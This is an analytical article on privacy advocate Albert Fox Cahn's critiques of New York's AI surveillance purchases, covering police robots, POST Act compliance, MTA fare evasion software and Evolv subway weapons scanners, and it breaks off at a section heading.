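# Albert Fox Cahn on AI in New York City Government under Eric Adams

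## Who Albert Fox Cahn is and what he argues about AI in city government

Albert Fox Cahn is an American lawyer and the founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights group. While Eric Adams was mayor of New York City, from 2022 to 2025, Cahn persistently criticized how public bodies there bought and used artificial intelligence. The tools in dispute included police robots, subway weapons scanners, fare evasion software and a chatbot for business owners.

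Cahn studied at Harvard Law School and then advised large companies on technology policy, antitrust law and privacy at the firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, according to *Albert Fox Cahn*, a profile by the Centre of Governance and Human Rights at the University of Cambridge. He founded S.T.O.P. in 2019. In *A New Chapter For S.T.O.P. & Me*, the letter announcing that he would step down as executive director, Cahn wrote that the group's work in the previous year included nearly a dozen freedom of information lawsuits and more than 20 state and city bills. Michelle Dahl, a civil rights attorney, took over in October 2025. Cahn remained a board member and "founder-in-residence", as Dahl wrote in *Introducing our new Executive Director!*, and went to Cambridge as a visiting scholar. He is a party to these disputes because his group sues for public records and contributed to the surveillance law that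 he accuses the police of breaking.

Adams, a Democrat and retired police captain, won office in 2021 partly by promising to reduce crime. He called himself a "computer geek", took his first three paychecks in cryptocurrency and explored a large expansion of facial recognition, as Hendrix (2023) recounts in *New York City's Techno-Authoritarian Mayor Unveils New Police Robots*. Adams said his enthusiasm for technology set him apart from his predecessor, Bill de Blasio, and promised transparency along with it.

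### Five claims

Cahn made his case piecemeal, in press statements, op-eds and interviews. It consists of five claims, and evidence could support one while undercutting another. He argues that officials buy technology based on vendors' marketing, without proof that it works, and that the city introduces these tools without the public notice the law requires. He says their errors and intrusions harm Black, Latino, immigrant and poor New Yorkers most. He also says that companies with political connections get attention from City Hall that their products don't merit, and that the city would do more good by spending the money on people and services.

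Cahn was using all five arguments by the end of 2024. The police robots of 2023 are the best example of how he combined them.

### The police robots

On April 11, 2023, Adams and his police commissioner, Keechant Sewell, presented three machines in Times Square. Digidog, made by Boston Dynamics, is a four-legged, 70-pound robot that an officer steers with a tablet. The Knightscope K5 is a nearly 400-pound security robot that patrols a set route by itself. StarChase is a launcher that sticks a GPS tracker onto a fleeing car. A police official put the cost at $750,000 and said the department had paid with forfeiture money. Hendrix noted that this probably kept the purchase outside the City Council's usual budget process.

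The mayor's case was mostly about officer safety. Adams argued that if an armed suspect barricades himself in a building, the police should send in Digidog instead of a person. De Blasio's administration had leased an earlier Digidog in 2020 and given it up after protests. Matthews (2023) reported in *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called 'creepy'* that Adams blamed "a few loud people" for that decision and said he did not operate that way. StarChase would get a 90-day trial, and K5 would get a trial in the Times Square subway station, at first with a human partner.

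S.T.O.P. (2023) responded the same day with a statement in which Cahn called the technology "biased, broken, and downright creepy" and asked the city to invest in human beings. He explained his reasoning further in *Mayor Adams: Ditch the RoboCops*, a New York Daily News op-ed he wrote within days of the event. K5, he wrote, would film in every direction, log nearby phones and read license plates, yet nobody had shown what good it would do. He argued that the police always claimed new technology would save lives, but past purchases had repeatedly failed to do so. A robot breaking into the apartment of someone in a mental health crisis, he added, would make the crisis worse. He also wrote that other cities had paid nearly $10,000 per StarChase device, so equipping the whole New York fleet would cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars while libraries and schools were short of money.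 He blamed Adams for not looking past "tech companies' marketing claims".

Parts of Cahn's op-ed are weak. He mocked the idea of K5, which moves at three miles an hour, rescuing hostages, but the robot Adams had proposed for standoffs was Digidog. He extrapolated the fleet-wide price from a small trial and gave no figures to support the word "biased". His stronger argument is that the burden of proof falls on the buyer, and there is later evidence on that point.

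*An Assessment of NYPD's Compliance with the POST Act* (2024), from the police inspector general's office within the New York City Department of Investigation, covers the robots' first year. K5 began work in September 2023, patrolling between midnight and six in the morning under police supervision. The trial ended in February 2024, and the department retired the robot. When the inspector general asked for information on the outcome, the police produced only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the trial had started. Their failure to provide any results is good support for Cahn's charge that evidence played little part.

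The other two machines did better. The inspector general cited several successful uses of StarChase that had reportedly made car chases less dangerous, which makes it more than the "gimmick" Cahn described in his op-ed. Digidog was used twice in 2023. A week after the Times Square event, it went with the fire department to a collapsed parking garage in Manhattan. The other time, the police sent it into a residential building, although the manufacturer advises against using it in homes and tells bystanders to stay at least two meters away. Cahn therefore had some reason to worry about robots in apartments.

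### How the POST Act works

Cahn's charge about missing notice depends on a city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act. The City Council passed it 44 to 6 in June 2020, after S.T.O.P. contributed to the text, as VentureBeat reported in *New York City Council passes law requiring NYPD to reveal its surveillance*. Cahn saw the law as a first step, telling the Queens Eagle in *New city law compels NYPD to explain surveillance tools and strategies* that "if you can't see a threat, you can't fight it."

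The New York City Administrative Code sets out the procedure under *Annual surveillance reporting and evaluation*. At least 90 days before the police department uses a new surveillance technology, it must post a draft "impact and use policy" on its website. The public then has 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner, who must consider them and, within another 45 days, post the final policy and send it to the mayor and the speaker of the Council. If the department enhances a tool it already has, or uses one in a new way, it adds an addendum to the old policy, with no comment period.

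Each policy has to cover ten items:

- what the technology can do
- the rules for using it, including any need for a court's permission
- how the department secures the data
- how long it keeps the data and who may use them
- whether members of the public can get access to the data
- which outside bodies receive them
- what training officers need
- how the department audits itself
- any tests of health and safety effects
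- any unequal impact of the policy on groups that the city's human rights law protects

Nothing on this list requires the police to show whether the technology works, so they could comply in full without publishing the kind of evidence Cahn wanted. The act also does not give the public or the Council a veto, since the commissioner only has to consider the comments.

The act also covers only the police department. It applies to equipment that the department operates or directs, except for office equipment, parking ticket devices, internal communications and cameras that protect city infrastructure. It does not cover the fire department, the schools, the city's website or the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state body that runs the subway and bought the fare evasion software.

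### What the inspector general found

Two days after the Times Square event, 13 groups led by S.T.O.P. wrote to the Council to demand action. In *13 Civil Rights Groups Demand City Council Hold NYPD Accountable* (2023), S.T.O.P. called the purchase of the robots illegal and said the act required notice and comment on any surveillance purchase. This overstates the act's requirement, which ties the 90 days to the first use of a new technology. A police spokesperson told City & State (2023) that cameras and GPS trackers already had policies and that the three machines were "enhancements" that needed only addenda.

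The findings in the inspector general's 2024 report supported the demand for 90 days' notice for only one of the three machines, Digidog, but supported the complaint about poor disclosure for all three. The police had covered Digidog under a policy for "situational awareness cameras", although it can open doors, lift objects, map a room in three dimensions and detect chemicals. The inspector general concluded that it should have had its own policy from its first use in 2021. For K5 and StarChase, the inspector general agreed with the police that addenda were enough, but what the addenda contained was inadequate. The department claimed to know of no safety issues with K5, although one of these robots had run over a toddler in a shopping center in 2016.

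The dispute over grouping several tools under one policy was not new. In *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the New York City Department of Investigation had found that the police "largely complied" with the duty to issue policies. But the policies relied on boilerplate so general that the inspector general could not carry out the audit the law requires, and grouping let the department start using new tools without telling anyone. City Comptroller Brad Lander cited the same finding in criticizing the department before the Council, in *Testimony by Comptroller Lander*.

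The police rejected 14 of the 2022 report's 15 recommendations. Based on this, S.T.O.P. said repeatedly through the spring of 2023 that the department had failed to comply with 93 percent of the watchdog's recommendations. The figure is correct, but it measures rejected advice. Jocelyn Strauber, then the commissioner of investigation, told a Council hearing in January 2025 that some of the recommendations had deliberately gone beyond what the statute required, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Reasons for NYPD's lower agreement rate with DOI recommendations* (2025). The rejection rate was still unusually high, since the police have rejected about 17 percent of the inspector general's recommendations across all subjects since 2015, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026).

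When the 2024 report came out, Cahn said in a statement from S.T.O.P. that the department "continues to break the law". He had stronger evidence than a year earlier, because the inspector general had found required information missing from every policy under review.

The New York City Council later moved the law toward his position. Its *Local Law 56 of 2025* requires separate policies for tools that differ in function and lists "cameras attached to autonomous robots" as an example. Adams neither signed nor vetoed it. In February 2026, after he had left office, the police published separate policies for tactical robots and for GPS trackers fired as projectiles. Both policies now appear on the NYPD's *POST Act* page.

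Cahn had no local data on bias in these tools, partly because nobody had to collect any. The 2020 act required the police to address the unequal impact of each written policy, which they could do without examining the technology. Only 5 of the 36 policies of 2021 went further. The inspector general also saw no sign that the department tracked the demographics of people in the cars on which it used StarChase. Since 2025, the amendment has required the police to address the impact of the technology itself.

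### Remark Holdings and the migrant shelter

The claim about connected vendors rests mainly on one episode, which journalists uncovered. Remark Holdings is an AI company based in Las Vegas, with business in China and heavy losses. Politico's *Adams aide under cloud of investigation pushed tech firm* (2024) reported that Timothy Pearson, a top adviser to Adams, insisted that fire department officials meet with the company at least four times that year. Part of the pitch was to replace fire guards, the people who watch a building for fire, with AI. Pearson had a personal relationship at the time with a consultant who worked for Remark. The fire department was unimpressed and declined to hire the company. The city still quietly tested the system as a fire detector at a migrant shelter in Brooklyn, and three lawmakers asked the city comptroller for an audit, according to Politico's follow-up,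 *Lawmakers call for audit of Adams* (2024).

In a September 30, 2024, statement (S.T.O.P., 2024), Cahn called this "just another example of politically connected tech firms" pushing expensive and invasive products at City Hall. He said that AI seemed costlier and more error-prone than smoke detectors, and that a migrant shelter was about the riskiest place for such surveillance. The statement gave no prices or error rates, and it called Remark a Chinese firm. It also compared the system with smoke detectors, although the company's pitch had compared it with human guards.

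The reporting does support Cahn on access, though. A company got repeated meetings through an adviser with a personal tie to its consultant, and then got a trial after the experts had said no. It did not win the fire department's business, so the episode is evidence about how a company got meetings and a trial, and weaker evidence about how the city awarded its large contracts. The POST Act did not apply because it covers only technology that the police operate or direct.

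### *Move Slow and Upgrade*

Cahn developed these complaints into a general theory with Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. *Move Slow and Upgrade* (Selinger and Cahn, 2026) contrasts disruptive innovation with the "upgrade", an incremental change with existing evidence of its benefits and drawbacks. Cahn uses the term "surveillance solutionism" for the opposite habit in his own field, buying unproven monitoring technology as a quick answer to a social problem. His stock example is the doorbell camera. He argues that its makers promised safety without data showing that it reduced crime, whereas the effects and prices of better locks and timed lights are known.

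Cahn and Selinger think that governments and companies overvalue big bets, though they do not reject all of them. In *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism* (Hendrix, 2026), Selinger listed several warning signs: the product is a solution in search of a problem, buyers fear missing out, and the seller never consulted the people who are supposed to benefit. At the book's launch in New York on March 4, 2026, which the Engelberg Center recorded as *Book Event* (2026), Cahn also warned of promises of huge returns at almost no cost and complete departures from proven practice.

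His advice there was to judge a technology by its median outcome rather than its best case. He said agencies buy technology the way people buy lottery tickets, hoping one purchase will get them out of an intolerable situation. He cited Adams as an "exemplar" of someone so obsessed with innovation that he loses sight of the problem he set out to solve.

The median is a sensible measure for a tool that runs all day, such as a weapons scanner or a chatbot. It fits Digidog less well, because a buyer can learn very little from a typical day about a machine that is rarely used. The police counted five deployments in all, three in 2021 and two in 2023, and the mayor always argued for it by pointing to the rare day when somebody armed is behind the door.

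Shira Ovide, the Washington Post reporter who interviewed Cahn at the launch, raised a different objection when they discussed the phone apps meant to warn people of exposure to Covid-19. Cahn said New York State had spent more than $20 million on the apps, though a phone cannot detect whether there is a wall between two people six feet apart. He preferred the approach of Massachusetts, which paid people to call the infected and trace their contacts. Ovide pointed out that hiring contact tracers is also expensive, difficult and flawed.

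Cahn answered that with an upgrade "it's written on the box," and that a government spending $10 million can estimate the benefits and harms beforehand. He said failed moonshots use up money while the old system decays, and cited the antiquated computers of American air traffic control. His answer addresses how predictable upgrades are, but it does not establish that they achieve more, and he gave no results for the Massachusetts program. His own remarks on the robots also fall short of this standard, because he asked Adams to invest in people without naming a program, price or expected effect.

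Cahn's line between an upgrade and a moonshot can also shift. When Ovide cited the mRNA vaccines as a big bet that paid off, Cahn replied that they grew out of decades of small improvements. He called the rush to deploy them "a classic upgrade", though he granted that the money might have bought nothing. In the interview with Hendrix, published three days earlier, he had called the same decision "a bit of a moonshot idea".

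## Contract records: the transit authority's fare evasion software

The MTA, not the Adams administration, bought the AI software that counts fare evaders in the New York subway. The MTA is a state authority and does not answer to the mayor. State lawmakers have introduced a bill to put the subway under municipal control in every legislative session since 2019, according to the New York State Senate (2023), but the city still lacks that control.

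The city's police enforce the fare in stations, and its Fair Fares program gives low-income riders a 50 percent discount. In March 2022 the police department announced a new drive against low-level offenses, and its officers issued about 80,000 civil summonses for subway fare evasion that year, according to the MTA's May 2023 fare evasion report. Cahn's warning about policing therefore concerns the city, although a state body made the purchase he objects to.

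### How the software became public

A panel of outside experts gave an early public account of the software in the MTA's report. They described "computer technology" that was counting unpaid entries at seven stations, and the MTA planned to add about two dozen more that year. The panel did not name the stations or the supplier.

S.T.O.P. obtained a redacted copy of the software contract under the Freedom of Information Law, which lets anyone request records from New York's public agencies, and sent it to NBC News. The contract identified the supplier as AWAAIT, an AI company in Barcelona, and showed that the MTA was experimenting with the system as early as July 2022, according to Gizmodo's *NYC Is Using AI to Scan Subway Fare Dodgers for ‘Research Purposes’*. NBC News used both documents for a story in July 2023. StateScoop's *NYC using AI to track subway fare evasion, report claims* credits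 NBC with the first news report on the tools.

S.T.O.P. (2023) announced that it had revealed a "previously unreported contract". That is accurate, although the MTA had disclosed the counting two months earlier. The announcement is dated July 7, but it links to NBC's story and has July 20 in its web address, so July 7 is probably a mistake.

### How DETECTOR works

AWAAIT developed its product, DETECTOR, with help from a European Union grant. The company's progress report, which the EU published as CORDIS's *Smart tool to protect public transport revenues, assets, passengers and mobility*, explains the system. A camera above the ticket barriers films people as they enter. Software analyzes the video in real time and picks out anyone who gets through without paying, for example by jumping a gate or following close behind a paying passenger. It then sends an alert to the smartphones of ticket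 inspectors, who can stop that person and leave everyone else alone. AWAAIT argues that seeing an inspector catch someone also deters other passengers from evading fares.

The MTA described a narrower use. Its spokesperson, Joana Flores, told Gizmodo that the tool served "to quantify the amount of fare evasion without identifying fare evaders." She said it did not flag evaders to the police but declined to comment on whether that policy could change, according to a passage Schneier (2023) quoted in *New York Using AI to Detect Subway Fare Evasion*.

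The software logs the time and method of each unpaid entry. To calculate the evasion rate, the MTA compares the number of unpaid entries with the number of fares its payment system recorded, so 16 unpaid entries and 84 fares give a rate of 16 percent. In the early data, people walked in through emergency exit gates in more than half of the unpaid entries. They climbed or jumped over turnstiles in about 20 percent, pulled the turnstile arm back and slipped through the gap in 16 percent, and ducked under in 12 percent.

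The contract supports part of Cahn's case. The MTA chose a company whose main selling point is catching individuals, so the capability that worried him was real. But the contract does not establish that the MTA used the alerts. The panel's chart of evasion by hour is titled "Fare Evasion Alerts", which suggests that the counts came from the product's alert function, but the MTA could have logged the alerts without sending them to anyone.

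A purchase agreement also can't show how often the software wrongly flags paying riders as evaders, or whether it does so more often for some groups than others. Gizmodo asked AWAAIT about accuracy and whether the system could detect faces. AWAAIT's founder, Xavier Arrufat, replied that the company respected its customers' privacy and commented only on what they had already disclosed. S.T.O.P. said the contract raised "bias questions", a fair description, because nobody had published data that could answer them.

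### The case for better counts

The MTA had a good reason to want this data. It estimated that fare evasion cost the subway $285 million in 2022. The $690 million figure in much of the news coverage also includes buses, commuter trains, bridges and tunnels. The MTA mainly measured subway evasion with a quarterly survey, in which about ten people made roughly 600 one-hour counts at randomly chosen gates. The survey produced a single rate for the whole system, with a margin of error of about 1 percent, and could not identify the worst stations or hours. The panel judged that paying people to count at all 472 stations would cost too much. A single camera running around the clock covers more hours in a month than the survey covered in a quarter.

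Better counts would also let the MTA test its remedies, such as the unarmed guards it had begun posting at emergency gates. The software could show whether evasion fell or people moved to the turnstiles. Cahn did not address this argument in his statement, although it resembles his demand that agencies find out whether something works.

But the panel was too quick to treat the software as reliable. The software measured an evasion rate of about 16 percent at seven stations, compared with 13.5 percent in the latest systemwide survey, and the panel called this a useful cross-check on the survey. Those stations may differ from the system as a whole, so the gap could come from the stations, the software or both. A better test would have people count evaders at the same gates during the same hours.

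### Did the counts lead to more policing?

Cahn warned mainly that the AI would "just become a pretext for policing stations even more aggressively." Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly told Gizmodo that it was hard to believe officials had no plans to use the system to expand policing.

The best evidence for this is in the MTA's own report. The panel urged the MTA and the police to build a new deployment system in which "fare evasion summonsing is based mostly on this dataset." On July 19, 2023, the MTA committed to carrying out the panel's recommendations in full, according to Mass Transit's *MTA is ready to combat toll and fare evasion* (2023). This plan was compatible with the assurance that the software did not flag riders to the police, because the MTA could withhold individuals' details and still use the totals to tell officers where and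 when to stand.

The panel thought this would make policing fairer, and it also recommended warnings for first offenses and more civilian enforcement. Officers were choosing stations based on complaints, crime statistics and tips from station staff, and the panel expected hard data to ease concerns that race or income drove those choices. But with cameras at only about 30 of 472 stations, the data would depend heavily on which stations the MTA had picked. The MTA declined to name them to Business Insider, according to London Reconnections' *NYC MTA to deploy AI at subway stations to track fare evasion*.

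Enforcement did become much more aggressive. Police figures in The Legal Aid Society's *City Data* (2026) add up to about 99,000 summonses and 12,450 arrests for fare evasion in 2025. In 2022, only about 2,100 stops led to anything more serious than a civil summons. The categories may not match exactly, but that can't explain such a large increase. The arrests continued under Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, with 3,188 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those arrested whose race police recorded, 94 percent were people of color.

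These figures fit Cahn's prediction, but they don't show that the software influenced enforcement. The police drive began in March 2022, before the earliest known trial of DETECTOR, and no public record connects a particular deployment to the software's counts. The racial disparity is also older than the software. The panel acknowledged that enforcement had long fallen "too heavily on people of color."

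### Where the video goes

Cahn also asked how the MTA was tracking riders and where it kept the data. Tim Minton, the MTA's communications director, told NBC that the agency stored videos of fare evaders on its own servers for a limited period, according to Progressive Railroading's *MTA using AI to track fare evaders* (2023). When Gizmodo asked how long, an official could not say.

There is no public information on whether the police could get the clips that AWAAIT's software had picked out. They already had some access to video of the same places, since the panel reported that they regularly found people wanted for serious crimes by reviewing security footage from the fare gates. In a slide presentation from April 2026, the MTA (2026) listed "enhanced video sharing" with law enforcement among its recent accomplishments. The system had more than 145,000 cameras by then.

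Since 2024, *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 1204* has barred the transit authority from using facial recognition or other "biometric identifying technology" to enforce fares. Software that counts evaders without identifying them remains legal. Mamdani, then a state assemblymember, said lawmakers had added the rule to protect New Yorkers' privacy, according to BK Reader. Will Owen, the communications director of S.T.O.P., welcomed the ban but pointed out that it left the MTA's other AI software in place (S.T.O.P., 2024).

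### From counting to alerts

In April 2025, the MTA described plans for AI that were closer to what Cahn had warned about. Michael Kemper, the MTA's chief security officer, said he was working with companies on software that would watch live video and automatically alert the police "if someone is acting out irrationally," according to Gothamist's *MTA wants AI to flag 'problematic behavior' in NYC subways* (2025). He called this "predictive prevention." A spokesperson said the technology would identify "behaviors, not people" and that the MTA would not use facial recognition.

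In a statement from S.T.O.P. (2025), Cahn, then its executive director, called the idea "creepy pseudoscience" and said such products make many mistakes and often have bias built in. The group also said the MTA had admitted to testing software that scores how rationally riders behave. That claim goes further than Kemper's remarks quoted in Gothamist, which were about seeing what was on the market and what would be feasible.

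Still, an MTA official was now openly proposing to connect AI video analysis to the police. In 2023, the agency had declined to rule out doing this with its fare software. The POST Act might not require notice of such a connection, since the MTA would run the software.

The MTA followed up with a formal request for information, *AI Video Analytics for Forbidden Objects, Unattended Items, Unsafe Behaviors* (2025), dated December 4 and reported in the news in January 2026. The MTA asked vendors for tools that could spot weapons, abandoned bags and "unusual or unsafe behaviors" on live video. The document does not mention fares, and the MTA said it would not award a contract based on the request. It wanted behavioral scientists to help define unsafe behavior, to avoid false alerts and reduce bias.

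Kemper argued that it would be "malpractice" not to explore the technology (Martine, 2026, *MTA Explores How to Use AI to Monitor Thousands of Cameras*). Jerome Greco, a Legal Aid attorney, asked whether the result would be "policing people for being strange". Owen compared the plan to the weapons scanners Adams had tried in the subway.

The newest project is further from Cahn's concern. The MTA wants to spend $5 million to $10 million testing front-of-train cameras that would warn the operator of people or objects on the tracks, according to *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people* (Khalifeh, 2026). The system could also track erratic movement at the platform edge, but its purpose is to prevent deaths. In 2021, 68 people died while trespassing on the tracks.

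### Gates that describe riders

The fare gates that the MTA began testing at 20 stations match the 2023 warning more closely. Three companies, Cubic, Conduent and STraffic, supplied them free for the trial. When someone doesn't pay, Cubic's gates record five seconds of video, and AI writes a physical description of the person and sends it to the MTA, according to The Record's *NYC explores using AI cameras to spot subway fare evaders*. In 2023, the MTA had defended AWAAIT's software by saying that it did not identify evaders. A description may not identify anyone by itself, but it is information about an individual that isn't needed for counting evaders.

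Michelle Dahl, who had succeeded Cahn at S.T.O.P., said in a February statement that using AI to describe riders was "an invitation for more racial profiling on the subway" (S.T.O.P., 2026). That risk is plausible if officers ever act on the descriptions, since a vague one could fit many people. But according to the reports, the descriptions go to the MTA, and neither Dahl nor the MTA offered sample descriptions or error rates. The Record cited facial recognition's lower accuracy on Black people, but this is weak evidence here because state law forbids the MTA from using facial recognition to enforce fares.

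Cubic says that such AI systems analyze movement and posture instead of faces, that trained staff usually review the alerts, and that the aim is to use anonymized information in aggregate. That aim is hard to reconcile with a written description of one rider. *Modern Fare Gates* (2026), an MTA presentation from March, still listed "data and detection accuracy" among the things the agency had yet to evaluate.

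On October 7, 2026, the MTA announced it would go ahead with a $1.1 billion plan to install modern gates at 150 stations. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *MTA moves ahead with $1.1B plan to put modern fare gates* that all three companies' gates have technology that tracks fare evasion.

### Poverty and the new gates

The results from the gates also bear on Cahn's 2023 claim that New Yorkers ride without paying because of poverty, lost MetroCards and limits on school passes, and that no amount of surveillance could make people pay a fare they can't afford. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) similarly called the software "more or less a Band-Aid", as quoted in EPIC's *USA Today* (2023).

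The MTA's panel found some support for this. Evasion rates were higher in poorer neighborhoods, though the panel had data for only a handful of subway stations and could not tell who the evaders were. The software's counts peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., when schools let out. But the panel watched people walk up to the turnstiles with MetroCards in hand and then go through an open emergency gate, so convenience explains part of the problem too.

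The MTA says the new gates have cut evasion by 35 percent. In preliminary data for one week in March, the rate fell from 15.1 to 4.6 percent at the entrance where it had been highest and from 2.1 to 1.7 percent where it had been lowest. Many people evidently stop evading when it becomes harder, but the rates alone can't show how many of them now pay, how many use another entrance and how many have stopped taking the train.

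Governor Kathy Hochul said the gates would save nearly $100 million a year. At that rate, they would take about 11 years to pay for themselves, not counting maintenance. The panel had also asked the city to double the income limit for Fair Fares so that another 500,000 people could get half-price rides, a remedy closer to Cahn's priorities.

Counting fare evaders did not by itself recover any fares. The MTA's estimate of its yearly subway losses rose from $285 million in 2022 to about $400 million in 2026, although the fare also rose from $2.75 to $3. The new gates reduce evasion mainly because their tall doors are hard to jump over or crawl under, and would do so without a camera that describes the people who get through.

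## Field counts: the Evolv weapons scanners in the subway

The weapons scanners were Adams's own project, whereas he did not control the MTA's fare software. In 2022 his administration tried machines made by Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx, and briefly at City Hall. In the summer of 2024 the police tried them in the subway. The hospital and the police both counted alarms, so there is public evidence of how often the scanners were wrong, but there is none for the fare software.

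### How a scanner works

An Evolv scanner is a walk-through gate about six feet tall. It sends low-frequency electromagnetic pulses, in the same range as a shop's anti-theft gates, through each person who passes. Sensors detect how metal objects respond, and software uses the objects' composition and shape to separate possible weapons from phones and keys, which people can leave in their pockets. Evolv says its system can screen up to 3,600 people an hour, as Offenhartz reported in *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI-based weapons detectors on subways* (2024).

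When the software detects a possible gun, it sends a photo and a three-second video to an officer's tablet, with a box marking the spot on the person's body. The NYPD's *Electromagnetic Weapons Detection System* (2024), the policy for the subway pilot, allowed officers to search only the marked area unless they had other grounds for suspicion. It also required them to record what had caused the alert.

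The operator can adjust the sensitivity. A higher setting catches more weapons but also sets off more false alarms, and a lower one does the reverse (Hell Gate, *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before*, 2024).

### How the subway searches ran

Adams announced the pilot on March 28, 2024, and the police posted a draft policy the same day, which started the 90-day notice period under the POST Act. They published the final policy on July 25 and began scanning the next day at Fulton Center in Lower Manhattan. Cahn's general complaint about missing notice therefore doesn't apply to the timing here, but the notice lacked detail. The Legal Aid Society objected in its *Comments on the NYPD March 28, 2024 Draft Impact and Use Policy* (2024) that the draft named no vendor and never mentioned AI, although the companies selling these scanners advertised it.

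The final policy added the scanners to the random bag checks that the police had run in the subway since 2005. A supervisor set how often riders were chosen, such as every tenth rider. Before paying the fare, the chosen rider walked through the scanner while an officer inspected any bag by hand. Riders could refuse, and refusing gave the police no grounds to stop them, but they then had to leave. Michael Kemper, then the police department's chief of transit, conceded at the launch that someone who refused could try another entrance, according to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2024).

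City & State (2024) reported that the police also narrowed the scanner's stated target by changing "potential weapon" to "firearm" in several places in the final policy, although Evolv marketed the scanner as able to detect many knives and some explosives too.

### What Cahn objected to

Cahn had opposed the idea since April 2022, the month a gunman wounded ten people on a Brooklyn train. In a statement from S.T.O.P., he argued that such systems mistake laptops and umbrellas for guns and that using them throughout the subway would take tens of thousands of officers. He said riders would be frisked "just because software thinks your MacBook is a pistol," and that New Yorkers of color would be affected most.

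When Adams announced the pilot, Cahn said a quick web search would have shown the mayor that federal authorities were investigating Evolv and that its shareholders were suing it for fraud (S.T.O.P., 2024). On July 17, he called the plan a "misguided PR stunt" and said precarious platforms were often a bigger danger than guns or knives (S.T.O.P., 2024). A week later, S.T.O.P. (2024) called the scanners "knockoff TSA [airport security] checkpoints" and predicted long lines, missed weapons or both. Cahn added that "even Evolv warned it was a mistake."

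That remark stretches what Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, had told investors in March. George called subways "not a place that we think is a good use-case", citing how searches would have to be run there and interference from the underground railway. He doubted that the scanners suited the subway, which is still damaging. In October, an anonymous source told the Daily News that the scanners had been having problems in the subway and that the last round of testing had concentrated on six difficult stations.

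The tradeoff Cahn describes between long lines and missed weapons comes from the scanners' sensitivity setting, and one school experienced both. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a student there was stabbed in October 2022 with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The FTC did not specify whether that was a share of scans or of alarms.

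### The hospital count

Hell Gate, a local news site, obtained the Jacobi results through a public records request. Over seven months, 194,000 people passed through the scanners and set off just over 50,000 alarms, about one for every four people. Around 43,800 of the alarms, or 85 percent, were false. Another 7,027, or 14 percent, were for law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons. Only 295 alarms, about 0.6 percent, were for weapons carried by anyone else: 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 items the hospital recorded as "other."

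Results did not improve over time. In September 2022, the last month, 95 percent of alarms were false. Daniel Schwarz, a privacy strategist at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), told Hell Gate that the few weapons found were "essentially a coincidence."

The data can't show whether Schwarz is right. Nobody searched the people who didn't set off an alarm, so it is unknown whether they carried weapons less often than the people who did. Finding 24 guns in a hospital has some value and gives some support to Adams, who said hospitals had told him the scanners were living up to expectations. The scanners also produced about 1,800 false alarms for each gun they found. The sensitivity setting at Jacobi is unknown, and another setting might have produced a different ratio.

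The police refused to release the results of the City Hall trial. They told Hell Gate that the data "would reveal non-routine techniques and procedures."

### The subway count

On August 27, 2024, Adams called the results of the subway pilot "very impressive," but the police did not publish any. They released a four-sentence statement in October, two months after the pilot ended and after repeated requests from reporters, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways*.

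In 30 days, the police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations. They found 12 knives and no guns, and counted 118 false alarms. They would not say whether the knives were illegal or pocket knives that riders may carry, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

The police reported an error rate of 4.29 percent, the share of scans that ended in a false alarm. An officer holding the tablet needs to know the share of alarms that are false. If the scanners detected all 12 knives, 118 of 130 alarms, or about 91 percent, were false. The share was higher if officers found some of the knives while checking bags by hand.

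| | Jacobi hospital, 2022 | Subway, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| False alarms | about 43,800 | 118 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | about 23% | 4.3% |
| False alarms as a share of alarms | about 85% | about 91% |
| Guns found, apart from officers' | 24 | 0 |

The scanners produced about a fifth as many false alarms per scan in the subway pilot as at the hospital. The bag checks may explain much of this difference. Laptops and umbrellas are typical causes of false alarms, and in the subway an officer inspected bags separately while their owners walked through the scanner. The police may also have chosen a lower sensitivity because they were looking for guns, or Evolv may have improved its software in the meantime. Officers had to record the cause of each of the 118 false alarms, but the police did not publish a breakdown.

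A slightly higher share of alarms was false in the subway than at Jacobi, because the hospital's figure counts alarms set off by armed officers as correct. Without those, more than 99 percent of the hospital's alarms would have been false.

### Why rare weapons make most alarms false

Suppose one subway rider in 10,000 carries a gun, so that 100 of every million riders are armed. A scanner that catches 99 percent of guns would detect 99 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 4.3 percent of unarmed riders, it produces about 43,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in roughly 430 is for a gun. The scanner classifies most riders correctly, but nearly all its alarms are false because unarmed riders far outnumber armed ones.

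The proportion of armed riders is unknown but probably small. The police seized 45 guns in the subway in 2023, according to the MTA's *ICYMI* (2024), and the system has about four million riders a day.

Adams's main claim about accuracy came in March, when he said that the "hit ratio" in police tests was "in the 99 percent range" and that even 70 percent would be better than nothing, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024) of the announcement. A hit ratio normally means the share of guns that the scanner catches. By the same arithmetic, it could be 99 percent while nine in ten alarms are false, so the mayor's figure is consistent with the pilot's results. It also doesn't address Cahn's complaint about people wrongly flagged. The police tested the machines by sending officers through with various objects, but gave no details that would let anyone check the 99 percent.

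Critics have sometimes overestimated the number of alarms. Schwarz applied Jacobi's alarm rate to the subway and estimated that scanning all four million daily riders would produce a million alerts. The pilot's rate would give about 170,000 false alarms a day. That is still unmanageable, but Adams was proposing only spot checks for the time being, though Offenhartz reported that he predicted all turnstiles would one day be able to detect guns.

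### What finding no guns means

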